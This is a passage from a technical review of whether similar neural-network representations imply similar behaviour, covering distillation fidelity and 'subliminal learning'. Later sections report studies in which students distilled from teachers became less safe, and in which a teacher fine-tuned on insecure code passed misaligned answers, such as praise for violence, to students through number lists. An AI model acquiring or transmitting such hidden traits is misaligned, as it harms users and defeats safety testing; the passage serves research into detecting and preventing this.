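These two prediction tests use the ordinary test set, so a good rank doesn't show that a measure can predict disagreement on unfamiliar inputs. A third test comes closer. It uses groups of networks trained on data with artificial shortcuts that reveal the right label always, sometimes or never, depending on the group. The benchmark then randomizes the shortcuts and records the networks' activations. A measure passes if it rates networks from the same group as more alike than networks from different groups. This can show whether a measure detects reliance on a shortcut, but only on inputs designed to expose that reliance.

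Usama and Chang found less encouraging results for language models. They gave 800 problems in mathematics, science and common sense to 14 open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and later added two with about 70 billion. The average CKA between two models' middle layers was 0.951 on problems where they gave different answers, compared with 0.906 where they gave the same answer. It was highest, at 0.959, where both were wrong.

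Part of this gap may be an artifact. The formula tends to give scores that are too high when a layer has many more units than there are inputs, as here, and the number of problems in each group varied from pair to pair. Another comparison, less affected by this problem because its groups were of similar size, found a CKA of 0.897 on 201 problems that few models solved and 0.830 on 224 that most solved. For mathematics alone, the order reversed, with 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. Higher scores therefore didn't reliably go with success or agreement.

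The score also depended on the layer. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer whose activations let a simple classifier predict, better than chance, whether the model's answer would be right. Average CKA between models was 0.875 before this point and 0.274 after it, so the models were much more alike in how they encoded a question than in how they produced an answer. Average CKA was higher between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained models (0.612), so a high score can come from the architecture and inputs alone.

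### When equal outputs force similar representations

For the last layer before the output, exact equality of outputs does constrain the representation. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, consider models that turn an input x into a vector f(x) and store another vector g(y) for every possible answer y. The probability of y is

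p(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all possible answers y′. Many image classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give the same probabilities for every input and answer, then, under a condition called *diversity*, their vectors f(x) are equal up to an invertible linear transformation.

Diversity requires that the differences between input vectors span the whole input space, and likewise for the answer vectors. The networks with hidden layers (y, 10u) and (y, 10v) break this condition because their readouts use only one of two directions. CKA can be low even when diversity holds, as with the layers (10a, b) and (a, 10b), which differ only by a linear transformation that isn't a rotation.

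The guarantee does not hold when the outputs are only nearly equal. Nielsen and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear transformation relates their representations.

1. Place the answer vectors g(y) around a circle, all with the same length ρ.
2. Place each input's vector f(x) closest in direction to the vector of its most probable answer, so that inputs with the same top answer form a cluster.
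3. Build a second model with the answers in a different order around the circle, and move each cluster along with its answer.
4. Increase ρ in both models.

The two models always have the same top answer. When ρ is small, they give different probabilities to the other answers, because each answer has different neighbors in the two models. As ρ grows, the top answer gets almost all the probability and the divergence approaches zero, but the clusters stay in different orders. In a simulation, raising ρ from 3 to 18 lowered the divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation between the representations never rose above about 0.001. A value of 1 would mean that a linear transformation relates them.

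Nielsen and colleagues found something similar in networks that had a two-dimensional last layer and were trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. In one network, the "truck" cluster lay between "automobile" and "ship", and in a retrained one it lay between "automobile" and "horse". Their test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, and their mean canonical correlation was 0.55. But the divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, so their outputs weren't close. The example shows that networks can perform similarly with different representations, which is a weaker claim than the theorem's. The last layer also has so few dimensions that each cluster can have only two neighbors if the clusters form a ring.

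Under a stricter measure of closeness, networks with similar outputs must have similar representations. Nielsen and colleagues define a distance based on logarithms of probabilities, so that differences between very improbable answers count too. If this distance is at most ε and the representations have M dimensions, then under conditions similar to diversity, a measure of their dissimilarity from 0 to 1 is at most 2Mε. With two dimensions, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.25. The distance between the two CIFAR-10 networks was about 1.55, which is too large for the bound to be informative. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks were closer by this distance and had more similar representations.

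### Why trained networks may be more alike than they need to be

The freedom is larger in layers further from the output. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, study networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinear step, which compute W₂W₁x. For any invertible table of numbers Q of the right size,

(W₂Q⁻¹)(QW₁)x = W₂W₁x,

so one can transform the hidden layer by Q without affecting the output. To show how far this goes, Braun and colleagues chose weights for which the hidden activations, plotted as points, form the outline of an elephant. They then trained a ReLU network on handwritten digits and reshaped its activations for 1,024 training images into a picture of two elephants. The network's answers stayed the same on the whole training set.

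Braun and colleagues offer an explanation for why ordinary training doesn't produce arbitrary hidden representations. In their linear networks, the hidden layer has to reflect the task if the network is to resist small random changes in its weights. Neither good performance on a second dataset nor resistance to noise in the inputs requires this. The expected loss under random weight changes grows with the size of the hidden activations and of the output weights, and all the solutions that minimize this loss have the same pattern of similarities between inputs in the hidden layer. Training methods that favor small weights may push networks toward these solutions. If so, two trained networks can have similar representations because they share an inductive bias, and the similarity is evidence about how they were trained as well as about what they compute.

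### When similar representations do imply similar function

Almudévar and Ortega prove that if the input determines the right answer, *representationally similar* layers are also *functionally similar*. Two layers are representationally similar if neither contains information about the input that the other lacks, and functionally similar for a task if neither contains information about the right answer that the other lacks. This result is consistent with the counterexample with identical hidden layers, because functional similarity is defined here by the information in the layers, not by the networks' outputs.

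The practical version allows only functions from a chosen family, such as the linear functions, to translate or read the layers. The family must be closed under composition, meaning that applying two members in turn gives another member. If members of the family can recover each layer exactly from the other, the layers are functionally similar under that family for every task whose answer the input determines.

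Functional similarity here concerns the best readouts that each layer would allow, not the readouts that the networks have, so the counterexample does not contradict the theorem. Both hidden layers in the counterexample allow perfect readouts of the sign of x₁ and the sign of x₂, but the networks disagree because they have different readouts. The converse of the theorem is false. For example, the layers (y, 10u) and (y, 10v) both allow a perfect readout of the sign of y, but nobody can recover u from the second layer or v from the first.

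The theorem also requires exact recovery. A linear function of (y, 10u) can recover 10u perfectly and z not at all, and still account for 100/101, or about 99%, of the variance in (z, 10u). A readout of the sign of z would then do no better than chance. Trained networks seem to avoid such extremes. In Almudévar and Ortega's experiments, the share of layer pairs with a stitching ratio above 0.95 approached 100% as the recovered share of variance approached 100%. The experiments covered only vision models, excluded transformers, and compared convolutional and simple layered networks only with others of the same type.

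### Every score depends on its inputs

A similarity score, like accuracy or a disagreement rate, applies only to the inputs on which it was measured. For example, a hidden unit that computes x₁ and one that computes x₁ + 5x₂ have a CKA of 1 if x₂ is 0 in every test input, even though they differ whenever x₂ is not 0.

Braun and colleagues prove a related result: in their linear networks, the hidden activations on the training inputs carry no information about the error on a second dataset, because the weights can act in any way on directions that the training inputs never use. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that a representation depends on both the trained model and the data run through it. To learn from a similarity score how networks treat unfamiliar inputs, a researcher would have to compute the score on such inputs. Comparing the networks'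 outputs on those inputs would show directly whether they agree.

### Do large models converge on one representation?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, according to which models converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable. It applies to models with different designs and training data, and even to models of different kinds of data, such as images and text. If it is true, one might expect large models to behave more and more alike too.

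The evidence came mainly from *neighbor overlap*, which measures how much two models agree on which inputs are closest to one another. This is a weak form of similarity. If one model places three inputs at positions 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 50, each input has the same nearest neighbor in both models. The overlap is therefore perfect, even though the distances are very different.

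Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested whether the trend might be an artifact. Scores can rise merely because models are larger, or because a researcher compares many pairs of layers and keeps the highest score. To estimate this effect, they repeatedly shuffled the inputs in one model's table so that the rows no longer corresponded, recomputed the score each time, and corrected the original score for what chance produces. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that the upward trend in CKA largely disappeared after the correction, while the trend in neighbor overlap remained. The models' representations became more similar in which inputs were neighbors, but not in how far apart the inputs were.

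Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the correction itself can remove the trend in CKA when researchers apply it to the highest score over many layers. They conclude that convergence beyond local neighborhoods is still an open question. A smaller study of four language models, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), found that related concepts clustered together in three of the models, but true synonyms did so in only one. The paper suggests from this that the models share statistics of their training text more than a deeper representation of meaning, though it says its data are not enough to settle the question.

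Even complete convergence would leave the readouts open. Write h₁ and h₂ for two models' hidden layers as functions of the input, and r₁ and r₂ for their readouts. The models are functionally equivalent on D if some transformation A satisfies two conditions:

h₁(x) = A(h₂(x)) for every x in D, and

r₂(h) = r₁(A(h)) for every h that the second model's hidden layer produces on D.

The hypothesis concerns only the first condition. The networks that read x₁ and x₂ meet that condition perfectly, with A leaving everything unchanged, but fail the second. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection on philosophical grounds, arguing that a stronger version of the hypothesis may need an account of how a system uses its representations to perform tasks.

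Convergence would make it easier to move a readout from one model to another. To try this, Usama and Chang trained a linear classifier on one model's activations to predict whether that model's answer was right, then applied it to another model. It was correct 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome, so the models shared a little information about whether they were right. Their answers hardly depended on this information, since removing the directions that the classifier relied on from a model's activations changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of its answers, depending on the test.

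## How closely a distilled student copies its teacher

In *distillation*, an engineer trains one network, the *student*, to reproduce the outputs of another, the *teacher*, usually to replace a large model or group of models with one that needs less computation to run. Most of the networks compared so far were not trained to match each other. Distillation is a direct attempt to produce functional equivalence on a chosen set of inputs, so its results indicate how much equivalence training can achieve.

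### The procedure

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues proposed the standard method in 2015. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, use it in this form:

1. Choose a set of inputs, the *distillation data*. These inputs need no labels, because the teacher supplies the answers.
2. Run the teacher on each input and record its *logits*, the raw scores z₁, z₂ and so on that it gives to the possible answers.
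3. Divide the logits by a number τ, the *temperature*, and convert them to probabilities: pⱼ = exp(zⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(zₖ/τ).
4. Run the student on the same input and convert its logits to probabilities qⱼ in the same way.
5. Change the student's weights to reduce the loss −τ² · Σ pⱼ log qⱼ.

Suppose the teacher's logits for a photograph are 6 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 0 for "truck". At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, so the loss depends almost entirely on "cat". At a temperature of 4, they are 59%, 28% and 13%, so the student also has to learn that this cat looks more like a dog than like a truck.

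For each input, the loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. A student that reached this minimum on all the distillation data would match every probability, not just the top answer, and so be functionally equivalent to the teacher on that domain. Engineers often add a second term that trains the student to predict the correct label. Stanton and colleagues left it out of their main experiments because they wanted the closest copy possible.

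### Fidelity and accuracy

*Fidelity* is how closely the student's outputs match the teacher's. Stanton and colleagues measure it by *top-answer agreement*, the share of inputs on which both networks give the same top answer, and by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, averaged over inputs. The divergence also reflects differences among the less likely answers.

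For text, how closely a student matches its teacher depends on whether you compare single words or whole responses. If a student matches the teacher's next word 99% of the time, independently at each step, it will reproduce a 100-word answer only 37% of the time. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) measures fidelity over complete responses.

Any two accurate models agree often, so high agreement doesn't prove that a student learned from its teacher. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a second, independent teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

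### Students that could have matched their teachers

In an easy case, distillation worked as intended. Stanton and colleagues trained a small network on 200 images of handwritten digits, then distilled it into a student of the same design. With enough distillation data (up to several hundred thousand images of handwritten characters), the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

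The results were much worse for ResNet-56, a deeper network, on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Teacher and student again had the same design, so the student could have copied the teacher exactly by having the same weights. Stanton and colleagues added up to 50,000 synthetic images, made by a generator trained on CIFAR-100, to the distillation data. As they added more, agreement on the test set rose but stayed below 80%, and the student's accuracy fell. With little synthetic data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, so the two must have disagreed on some images. When the teacher instead averaged the probabilities of three networks, synthetic data slightly raised both agreement and the student's accuracy.

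Other tasks gave similar results. In the table, all students are single networks.

| Task | Networks in the teacher | Teacher accuracy | Student accuracy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 1 | 79.4% | 80.4% | 86.5% |
| Judging film reviews | 5 | 82.2% | 81.2% | 90.8% |
| ImageNet photographs | 1 | 74.8% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 5 | 76.7% | 75.6% | 88.4% |

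The 85.5% agreement on ImageNet is barely higher than the agreement between networks trained independently. D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 networks, which differed only in random seed, agreed on 84.0% of ImageNet photographs on average. The two studies trained their networks differently, so the comparison is rough.

### Why the students fell short

Stanton and colleagues tested three main explanations for why students don't fully match their teachers. The first, that students lack the capacity, can't explain the mismatch when student and teacher have the same architecture. Making students deeper than the networks in the teacher also raised agreement by at most two or three percentage points.

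Students might also fail to match their teacher because the distillation data are unsuitable or too few. When the teacher was made up of five networks, training the student on randomly cropped and flipped training photographs gave 84.5% agreement with the teacher on the test set. The best of the more elaborate methods, blending pairs of photographs, gave 86%. Adding random noise or unrelated photographs of house numbers made the results worse. In another experiment, students trained on photographs not used to train the teacher agreed with it more than students that reused its training photographs, but were less accurate.

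The remaining explanation is that training fails to make the student match its teacher closely even on the distillation data. With 50,000 synthetic images, the ResNet-56 student agreed with its teacher on only 95% of the inputs it was trained to match. With photographs that were randomly rotated, turned upside down and recolored, agreement fell to about 60%. A smaller student, ResNet-20, agreed with its teacher on 79% of the distillation data after the usual 300 passes and on 83.3% after 5,000.

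Stanton and colleagues started ResNet-20 students at points on the straight line between random weights and the teacher's final weights. Students that started up to a quarter of the way toward the teacher ended in a low-loss region separate from the teacher's and often disagreed with it. Students that started three-eighths of the way reached nearly 100% agreement with the teacher on the distillation data. Weights that copy the teacher closely therefore exist, but ordinary training from a random start didn't reach them.

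Giving students the same initial weights as the teacher made no difference. Their agreement with the teacher on the test set was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students with other random initial weights. The students' hidden layers nevertheless had a CKA of 0.89 to 0.95 with the teacher's, another case of similar representations with different outputs.

Optimization can't fully explain why students differ from their teachers, though Stanton and colleagues call it a root cause. ResNet-56 students distilled on lightly altered photographs matched their teachers' top predictions almost perfectly on that data, but still disagreed with them on about 15% of test photographs. The close match may mean little, since the teachers were almost always right on their own training photographs and a student could match them there by learning the correct labels. More varied data would provide more information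 about the teacher's function on other inputs, but matching the teachers on such data was harder.

### Does fidelity go with better performance?

Two studies from 2025 seem to disagree about whether students that copy their teachers more closely perform better. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) varied how much of the teacher's training data the student received. For each amount, they trained one student on the teacher's probabilities and an identical one on the labels. With 10% of CIFAR-100, the label-trained student was 35.4% accurate and the distilled one 60.8%. With all the data, distillation improved accuracy by only 2.1 percentage points. Across dataset sizes, the gain in accuracy correlated strongly and positively with the gain in agreement with the teacher, although agreement never reached 100%.

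Part of this correlation follows from arithmetic, because the share of inputs on which two models agree can't exceed 100% minus the difference between their accuracies. If the teacher was about 74% accurate, as networks trained on labels with all the data were, the label-trained student could agree with it on at most 61% of inputs and the distilled one on up to 86%. A large gain in accuracy toward the teacher's level therefore allows a large gain in agreement. The correlation doesn't establish that copying the teacher caused the improvement, though Lanzillotta and colleagues suggest that it may have.

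Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, studied language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They measured how often student and teacher gave the same final answer, and used BLEU, a score that counts shared sequences of words, to measure how closely the wording of their reasoning matched. The correlations below range from −1 to 1.

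| Study | Students compared | Measure of fidelity | Relation to performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanton and colleagues | same design, more or less synthetic data | top-answer agreement | negative with one teacher network, slightly positive with three |
| Lanzillotta and colleagues | same design, different amounts of training data | gain in agreement over a label-trained student | strongly positive |
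| Ramesh and colleagues | different sizes, teachers and methods | same final answer | −0.63 to −0.09 in mathematics, −0.32 to 0.21 in common sense |
| Ramesh and colleagues | different sizes, teachers and methods | similar wording of reasoning | −0.25 to 0.30, none significant |

Ramesh and colleagues summarize the link between agreement and performance in mathematics as insignificant, but the correlation was significantly negative for two of the six tests. It is also unclear what "performance" means here, since they describe it as *improvement* after distillation for similar tables. If it means that here too, a negative correlation isn't surprising, because a student that was already good would agree with its teacher often and have little room to improve.

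The two studies from 2025 are compatible. Lanzillotta and colleagues compare each student with an identical one trained on the same inputs, and their largest gains come when the student has little data and is far less accurate than the teacher. To catch up, such a student must reproduce many of the teacher's right answers. Ramesh and colleagues pool students of different sizes with different teachers, and use the level of agreement instead of the gain. A student close to its teacher's accuracy can agree with it more or less often without a change in accuracy, since some disagreements correct the teacher's errors and others add new ones.

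*Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a coding agent with the teacher it had learned from, and also found little connection between copying and success. The student's successful attempts shared 20.4% of the teacher's tool-use patterns, and its failed attempts shared 19.3%. The paper suggests that copying the teacher's procedure could improve success, but a difference of about one percentage point is weak support for that.

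High fidelity doesn't guarantee good performance either. In *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, Hara and Hino (2026) analyze a mathematical model in which the true task depends on a factor that the teacher can't represent. As this factor becomes more important, the student copies the teacher just as closely as before but makes larger errors on the task.

### Agreement away from the distillation data

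These agreement figures are weak evidence about unfamiliar inputs. Stanton and colleagues measured agreement only on ordinary test sets and the distillation data, and used unrelated photographs to train students but not to test them. Evidence about other inputs is mostly indirect. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (Wang, 2026) cites MetaCompress, a study of distilled code models in which programs were changed without altering what they do. The study found differences in behavior between teacher and student of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed.

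Differences in failure rates can also set a lower limit on disagreement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, collected the replies of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three smaller models on them. They tested all the models on a separate set of 3,150 harmful prompts, partly in other languages, and had another language model judge the replies.

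| Model | Unsafe replies before distillation | Unsafe replies after distillation |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

After distillation, the Gemma student's replies were unsafe 18.5 percentage points more often than the teacher's, so the two models' replies differed in safety on at least 18.5% of the prompts. The increase for Llama could be due to chance, but repeated runs confirmed the increases for the other two students. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the increases were partly caused by the teacher's more nuanced replies, which discussed a sensitive subject without giving harmful help. Removing such replies from the distillation data made two of the students safer. The students learned only from the teacher's text, not its probabilities, so this was a looser form of copying than Stanton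 and colleagues' method.

Distillation on one kind of input can also change a student's behavior on another, even when the training data is harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones on ordinary instructions. On one safety test, a Gemma student complied with 16% of harmful requests before distillation. Afterward it complied with 51% if the training examples had the usual chat formatting, but only 19% if they didn't. These figures compare the student with itself before distillation, not with its teacher, so they don't measure fidelity.

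A student can also resemble its teacher on inputs outside the distillation data. *Imprinting* (2026) found that students trained on different teachers' correct answers to the same questions made different choices in an unrelated scenario. Some traits pass from teacher to student even when the training data are unrelated to them.

### Is low fidelity harmless if the student is accurate?

A company that only needs a network to label photographs correctly has little reason to care whether the student copies the teacher. The single-teacher students in the first table were slightly more accurate than their teachers, while perfect copies would only have matched them. Wang agrees that some of a teacher's behavior isn't worth preserving.

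Low fidelity matters when someone uses evidence about one network to draw conclusions about the other. For example, people sometimes distill a complicated network into a simple one in order to explain it. If the two often disagree, an explanation of the simple network may be wrong about the original. A student can also give the right top answers without matching the teacher's reliable probabilities. When Stanton and colleagues distilled groups of networks, the student with the highest fidelity always had the most reliable probabilities, though it was not always the most accurate.

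The risk is greatest for safety tests. Shubham, Vyas and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models*, point out that the distillation data may contain few examples that bear on truthfulness or ethics, so a student can match its teacher's accuracy and still differ in these respects. Suppose a company tests a teacher on harmful requests, finds that 1% of its replies are unsafe, and releases a distilled student on the strength of that result. Let u_T and u_S be the shares of unsafe replies from the teacher and the student, and d the share of requests on which exactly one of them replies unsafely. Then

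u_S ≤ u_T + d.

If d is 0.5%, at most 1.5% of the student's replies are unsafe. If d is 15%, the limit is 16%, and the teacher's good result provides almost no reassurance. The company has to measure d on the harmful requests themselves, because agreement on ordinary questions puts no limit on it. But that requires running the student on those requests and judging its replies, which gives the student's unsafe rate, u_S, directly and makes the teacher's result unnecessary.

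## Traits passed from teacher to student through unrelated data

Distillation can change a student's behavior on inputs unrelated to the distillation data. In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a language model fine-tuned on lists of numbers generated by a model that preferred owls came to prefer owls too. They call it *subliminal learning* when a student acquires its teacher's trait from data semantically unrelated to that trait. *Nature* published the full study, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2026), in April 2026.

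### Owls in number sequences

The main experiment used GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, as both teacher and student.

1. Give the model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the user's message) telling it that it loves owls and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher.
2. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers 30,000 times. Delete every reply that is not a plain list, which leaves only digits, spaces and basic punctuation, and keep 10,000 of the rest.
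3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the model on these lists, without the system prompt. This copy is the student.
4. Ask the student for its favorite animal in 50 different wordings, 200 times each.

GPT-4.1 nano named owls 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterward. Students also named four other animals and five kinds of tree more often when their teachers favored them. Training on number lists can't by itself explain these results, because students showed no comparable shift when the lists came from a model without a system prompt, and they didn't name owls more often when their teachers preferred a different animal.

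Cloud and colleagues looked for hidden references to the animals in the number lists and found none. A language model asked to identify the trait from the lists did no better than chance. Putting the lists in a model's prompt, instead of fine-tuning it on them, didn't change its preferences. Shuffling the numbers greatly weakened the effect, so part of the signal is in their order.

### Misaligned answers

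The same method can transmit harmful behavior. The teacher was GPT-4.1 fine-tuned to write insecure code. Earlier research had found that this fine-tuning causes a model to give *misaligned* answers, such as praise for violence, to unrelated questions. Cloud and colleagues deleted any list containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. They then asked the students eight neutral questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and had a language model judge the replies.

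Almost 10% of the student's replies were misaligned. The rate was 0% for the original GPT-4.1 and under 1% for students of two control teachers, one fine-tuned on secure code and the other on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. In another version, the misaligned teacher wrote out solutions to school mathematics problems. A filter removed 56% of the solutions because they were wrong or another model flagged them as suspicious, but about 8% of the student's replies were still misaligned. Written solutions leave more room for subtle hints than lists of digits do.

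These percentages don't estimate how often such a student would misbehave in ordinary conversation. The test questions also asked for replies in a format resembling the training data, which the researchers found made the effect larger.

### Different base models

Students did not reliably acquire the preference when their teacher came from a different base model. This held for most pairs of GPT models and for GPT-4.1 nano paired with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Cloud and colleagues used only animals that each of the two models could pass on to a copy of itself, so the choice of animal doesn't explain the failure. The result suggests that the numbers don't contain a general hint about owls, because any capable student should be able to learn from such a hint.

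GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were an exception, since each passed preferences to the other. According to an OpenAI developer, these two models started from the same initial weights, whereas GPT-4.1 mini and nano did not.

### The theorem for one small step

A short calculation shows why shared starting weights matter. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both networks start, and suppose training has moved the teacher a small distance to θ₀ + δ. For each input x, let J be the table of derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights at θ₀. If the student moves to θ₀ + s, its outputs differ from the teacher's by approximately Js − Jδ, so its squared loss on x is

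½‖Js − Jδ‖².

At the start s is zero, and the gradient of this loss is −JᵀJδ. One step of gradient descent with learning rate α therefore gives the student the update

s = α Σ JᵀJδ,

where the sum runs over the training inputs. The inner product of the two updates is

δ·s = α Σ ‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0.

A sum of squares can't be negative, so the student never moves against the teacher's update, whatever the inputs are. If the teacher's update was a small step down the gradient of some loss L, so that δ = −ε∇L, then the student's step changes L by about ∇L·s = −(δ·s)/ε, which is zero or negative. The student improves on the teacher's task without seeing any of the teacher's training data, unless Jδ is zero for every input, meaning that the teacher's update has no first-order effect on the outputs the student imitates. Cloud and colleagues also prove the result for cross-entropy loss.

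If the student starts from different weights than the teacher did, it has its own table of derivatives, J′, and J′ᵀJ replaces JᵀJ. The inner product is then not a sum of squares, so it can have either sign. If the starting outputs also differ, most of the student's first step moves its outputs toward those the teacher had before training.

A network with three weights, w, a and b, shows the difference. For an input x, its hidden unit computes wx, its *task output* is a·wx and its *side output* is b·wx. All three weights start at 1. Training on the task raises the teacher's w and a to 1.1, so its task output becomes 1.21x. Its side output also changes, to 1.1x, because both outputs use w.

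Two students learn to match only the side output, in very small steps:

| Student's starting weights | Both outputs before training | Side output after training | Task output after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 1, a = 1, b = 1 | x | 1.1x | 1.049x |
| w = 10, a = 0.1, b = 0.1 | x | 1.1x | 1.00001x |

The first student starts with the same weights as the teacher, and training raises both w and b to √1.1, or about 1.049, which moves its task output almost a quarter of the way to the teacher's. For the second student, changing b lowers the loss much more effectively than changing w, so w hardly moves and the student learns practically none of the task. Both students computed the same function on every input before training, and both match the teacher's side output perfectly afterward. Only their starting weights explain the difference in how much of the task they learned.

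### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one small step by each network. Over a long training run the derivatives in J change, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that later steps will still help. It also sets no minimum size for the improvement, which could be too small to notice.

The experiments depart from the theorem's assumptions in other ways. The students learned from a filtered sample of the teacher's replies, not from its full output probabilities. In the main owl experiment, the teacher had a system prompt but unchanged weights, so there was no update δ. The effect also appeared with fine-tuned teachers, however. For the misaligned teacher, L measured how well it reproduced insecure code. The theorem therefore implies that a student's first step improves its score on that code, but not that the student will give misaligned answers to questions about ruling the world.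 Cloud and colleagues say that the exact conditions for subliminal learning in practice remain an open question.

### Learning digits from noise

The theorem applies more directly to a small image classifier. Cloud and colleagues built a network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and some extra, meaningless outputs. They trained the teacher on handwritten digits, using only the ten digit outputs in the loss. The extra outputs changed anyway, because they depend on the same hidden layers. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the extra outputs, on images of random noise. Its training data contained no digits or labels, yet it could then classify handwritten digits with high accuracy.

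*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with a single hidden layer. The student reached 75.16% accuracy when it shared the teacher's starting weights and 9.52%, about chance level, when it didn't. Training only the hidden layer gave 73.11%, while training only the weights of the extra outputs gave 8.37%, the same as no distillation. The student therefore learned to recognize digits through changes in the hidden layer. Its digit outputs could use these changes because they had the teacher's starting weights.

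A student can partly make up for starting with different weights from its teacher. Cloud and colleagues first trained such students to imitate the untrained teacher's extra outputs, then distilled the trained teacher into them. In a test with three extra outputs, the students' accuracy leveled off at around 37%.

The students here depended on sharing their teacher's initial weights because they learned from noise images and meaningless outputs, which can't teach the task without that shared start. Stanton and colleagues found no such dependence: their students agreed with their teachers equally often whether or not they shared initial weights. Those students learned from photographs like the ones in the test, with the teacher's answers for the classes in question, and such data can teach the task from any starting point.

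### Replications in open models

OpenAI no longer offers the fine-tuning service that the main experiments used, so replications have relied on models with public weights. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) confirmed the general effect in Qwen2.5-7B. The effect was stronger when the teacher favored some politicians than when it favored animals. The student whose teacher favored Donald Trump named him in about 78% of replies, compared with 0.06% for a student trained on ordinary number lists.

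Other tests gave weak or contrary results. Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs or tigers after training on lists from teachers with a preference for those animals. The effect was smaller in Google's Gemma 3 4B and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Chess moves transmitted preferences less well than numbers did, though many of the moves were probably illegal. Lists of one-digit numbers worked better than lists of three-digit numbers, the opposite of what van der Weijden and colleagues had expected. Fine-tuning also reduced the Qwen students' rate of proper answers to the animal question from 99% to about half.

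The original study found uneven results in Qwen and Gemma. In Qwen, the effects were large for a few animals and weak or negative for most others. Reports conflict for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Nief, Fu and colleagues found no effect (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026), but Hadley and Gultepe found that students of prompted teachers named the target animal almost every time (*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, 2026). Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many number lists and searched for the training settings that worked best, which may account for the difference.

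### Low-rank training and matching prompts

Most of these experiments used *LoRA*, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing a model's original weights and training a small addition to them. For each table of weights, the addition is the product of two thin tables, whose width, called the *rank*, limits how complex the addition can be. Nief and colleagues found that subliminal learning in Qwen was weak at very low and very high ranks. Cat preferences transferred best at rank 8 and eagle preferences at rank 64. When they trained all the weights instead, the effect disappeared.

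The transfer also depended on the system prompt. The next table shows how often Qwen students at rank 32 mentioned wolves when asked for their favorite animal. Their teacher's favorite animal was the wolf, and the original model mentioned wolves 8.9% of the time. The "Qwen" and "ChatGPT" prompts only give the model that name, state who made it, and describe it as a helpful assistant.

| System prompt in training | Tested with "Qwen" | Tested with "ChatGPT" | Tested with none |
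|---|---|---|---|
| "Qwen" | 50.4% | 19.9% | 12.9% |
| "ChatGPT" | 0.7% | 95.7% | 13.0% |
| None | 2.3% | 18.8% | 16.0% |

A tester who used only the "Qwen" prompt would conclude that the second student had no preference for wolves. Nief and colleagues also switched the LoRA addition on and off for individual words. For the cat and eagle students, applying it only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt produced most of the effect.

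The evidence doesn't fully support the word "artifact" in their title. The digit students learned without LoRA, and OpenAI has not published the details of its fine-tuning method, so nobody outside the company can say whether the owl result depended on low-rank training. LoRA is also a common way to fine-tune language models, so an effect that occurs only with LoRA could still matter in practice.

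### Where the signal is and how it accumulates

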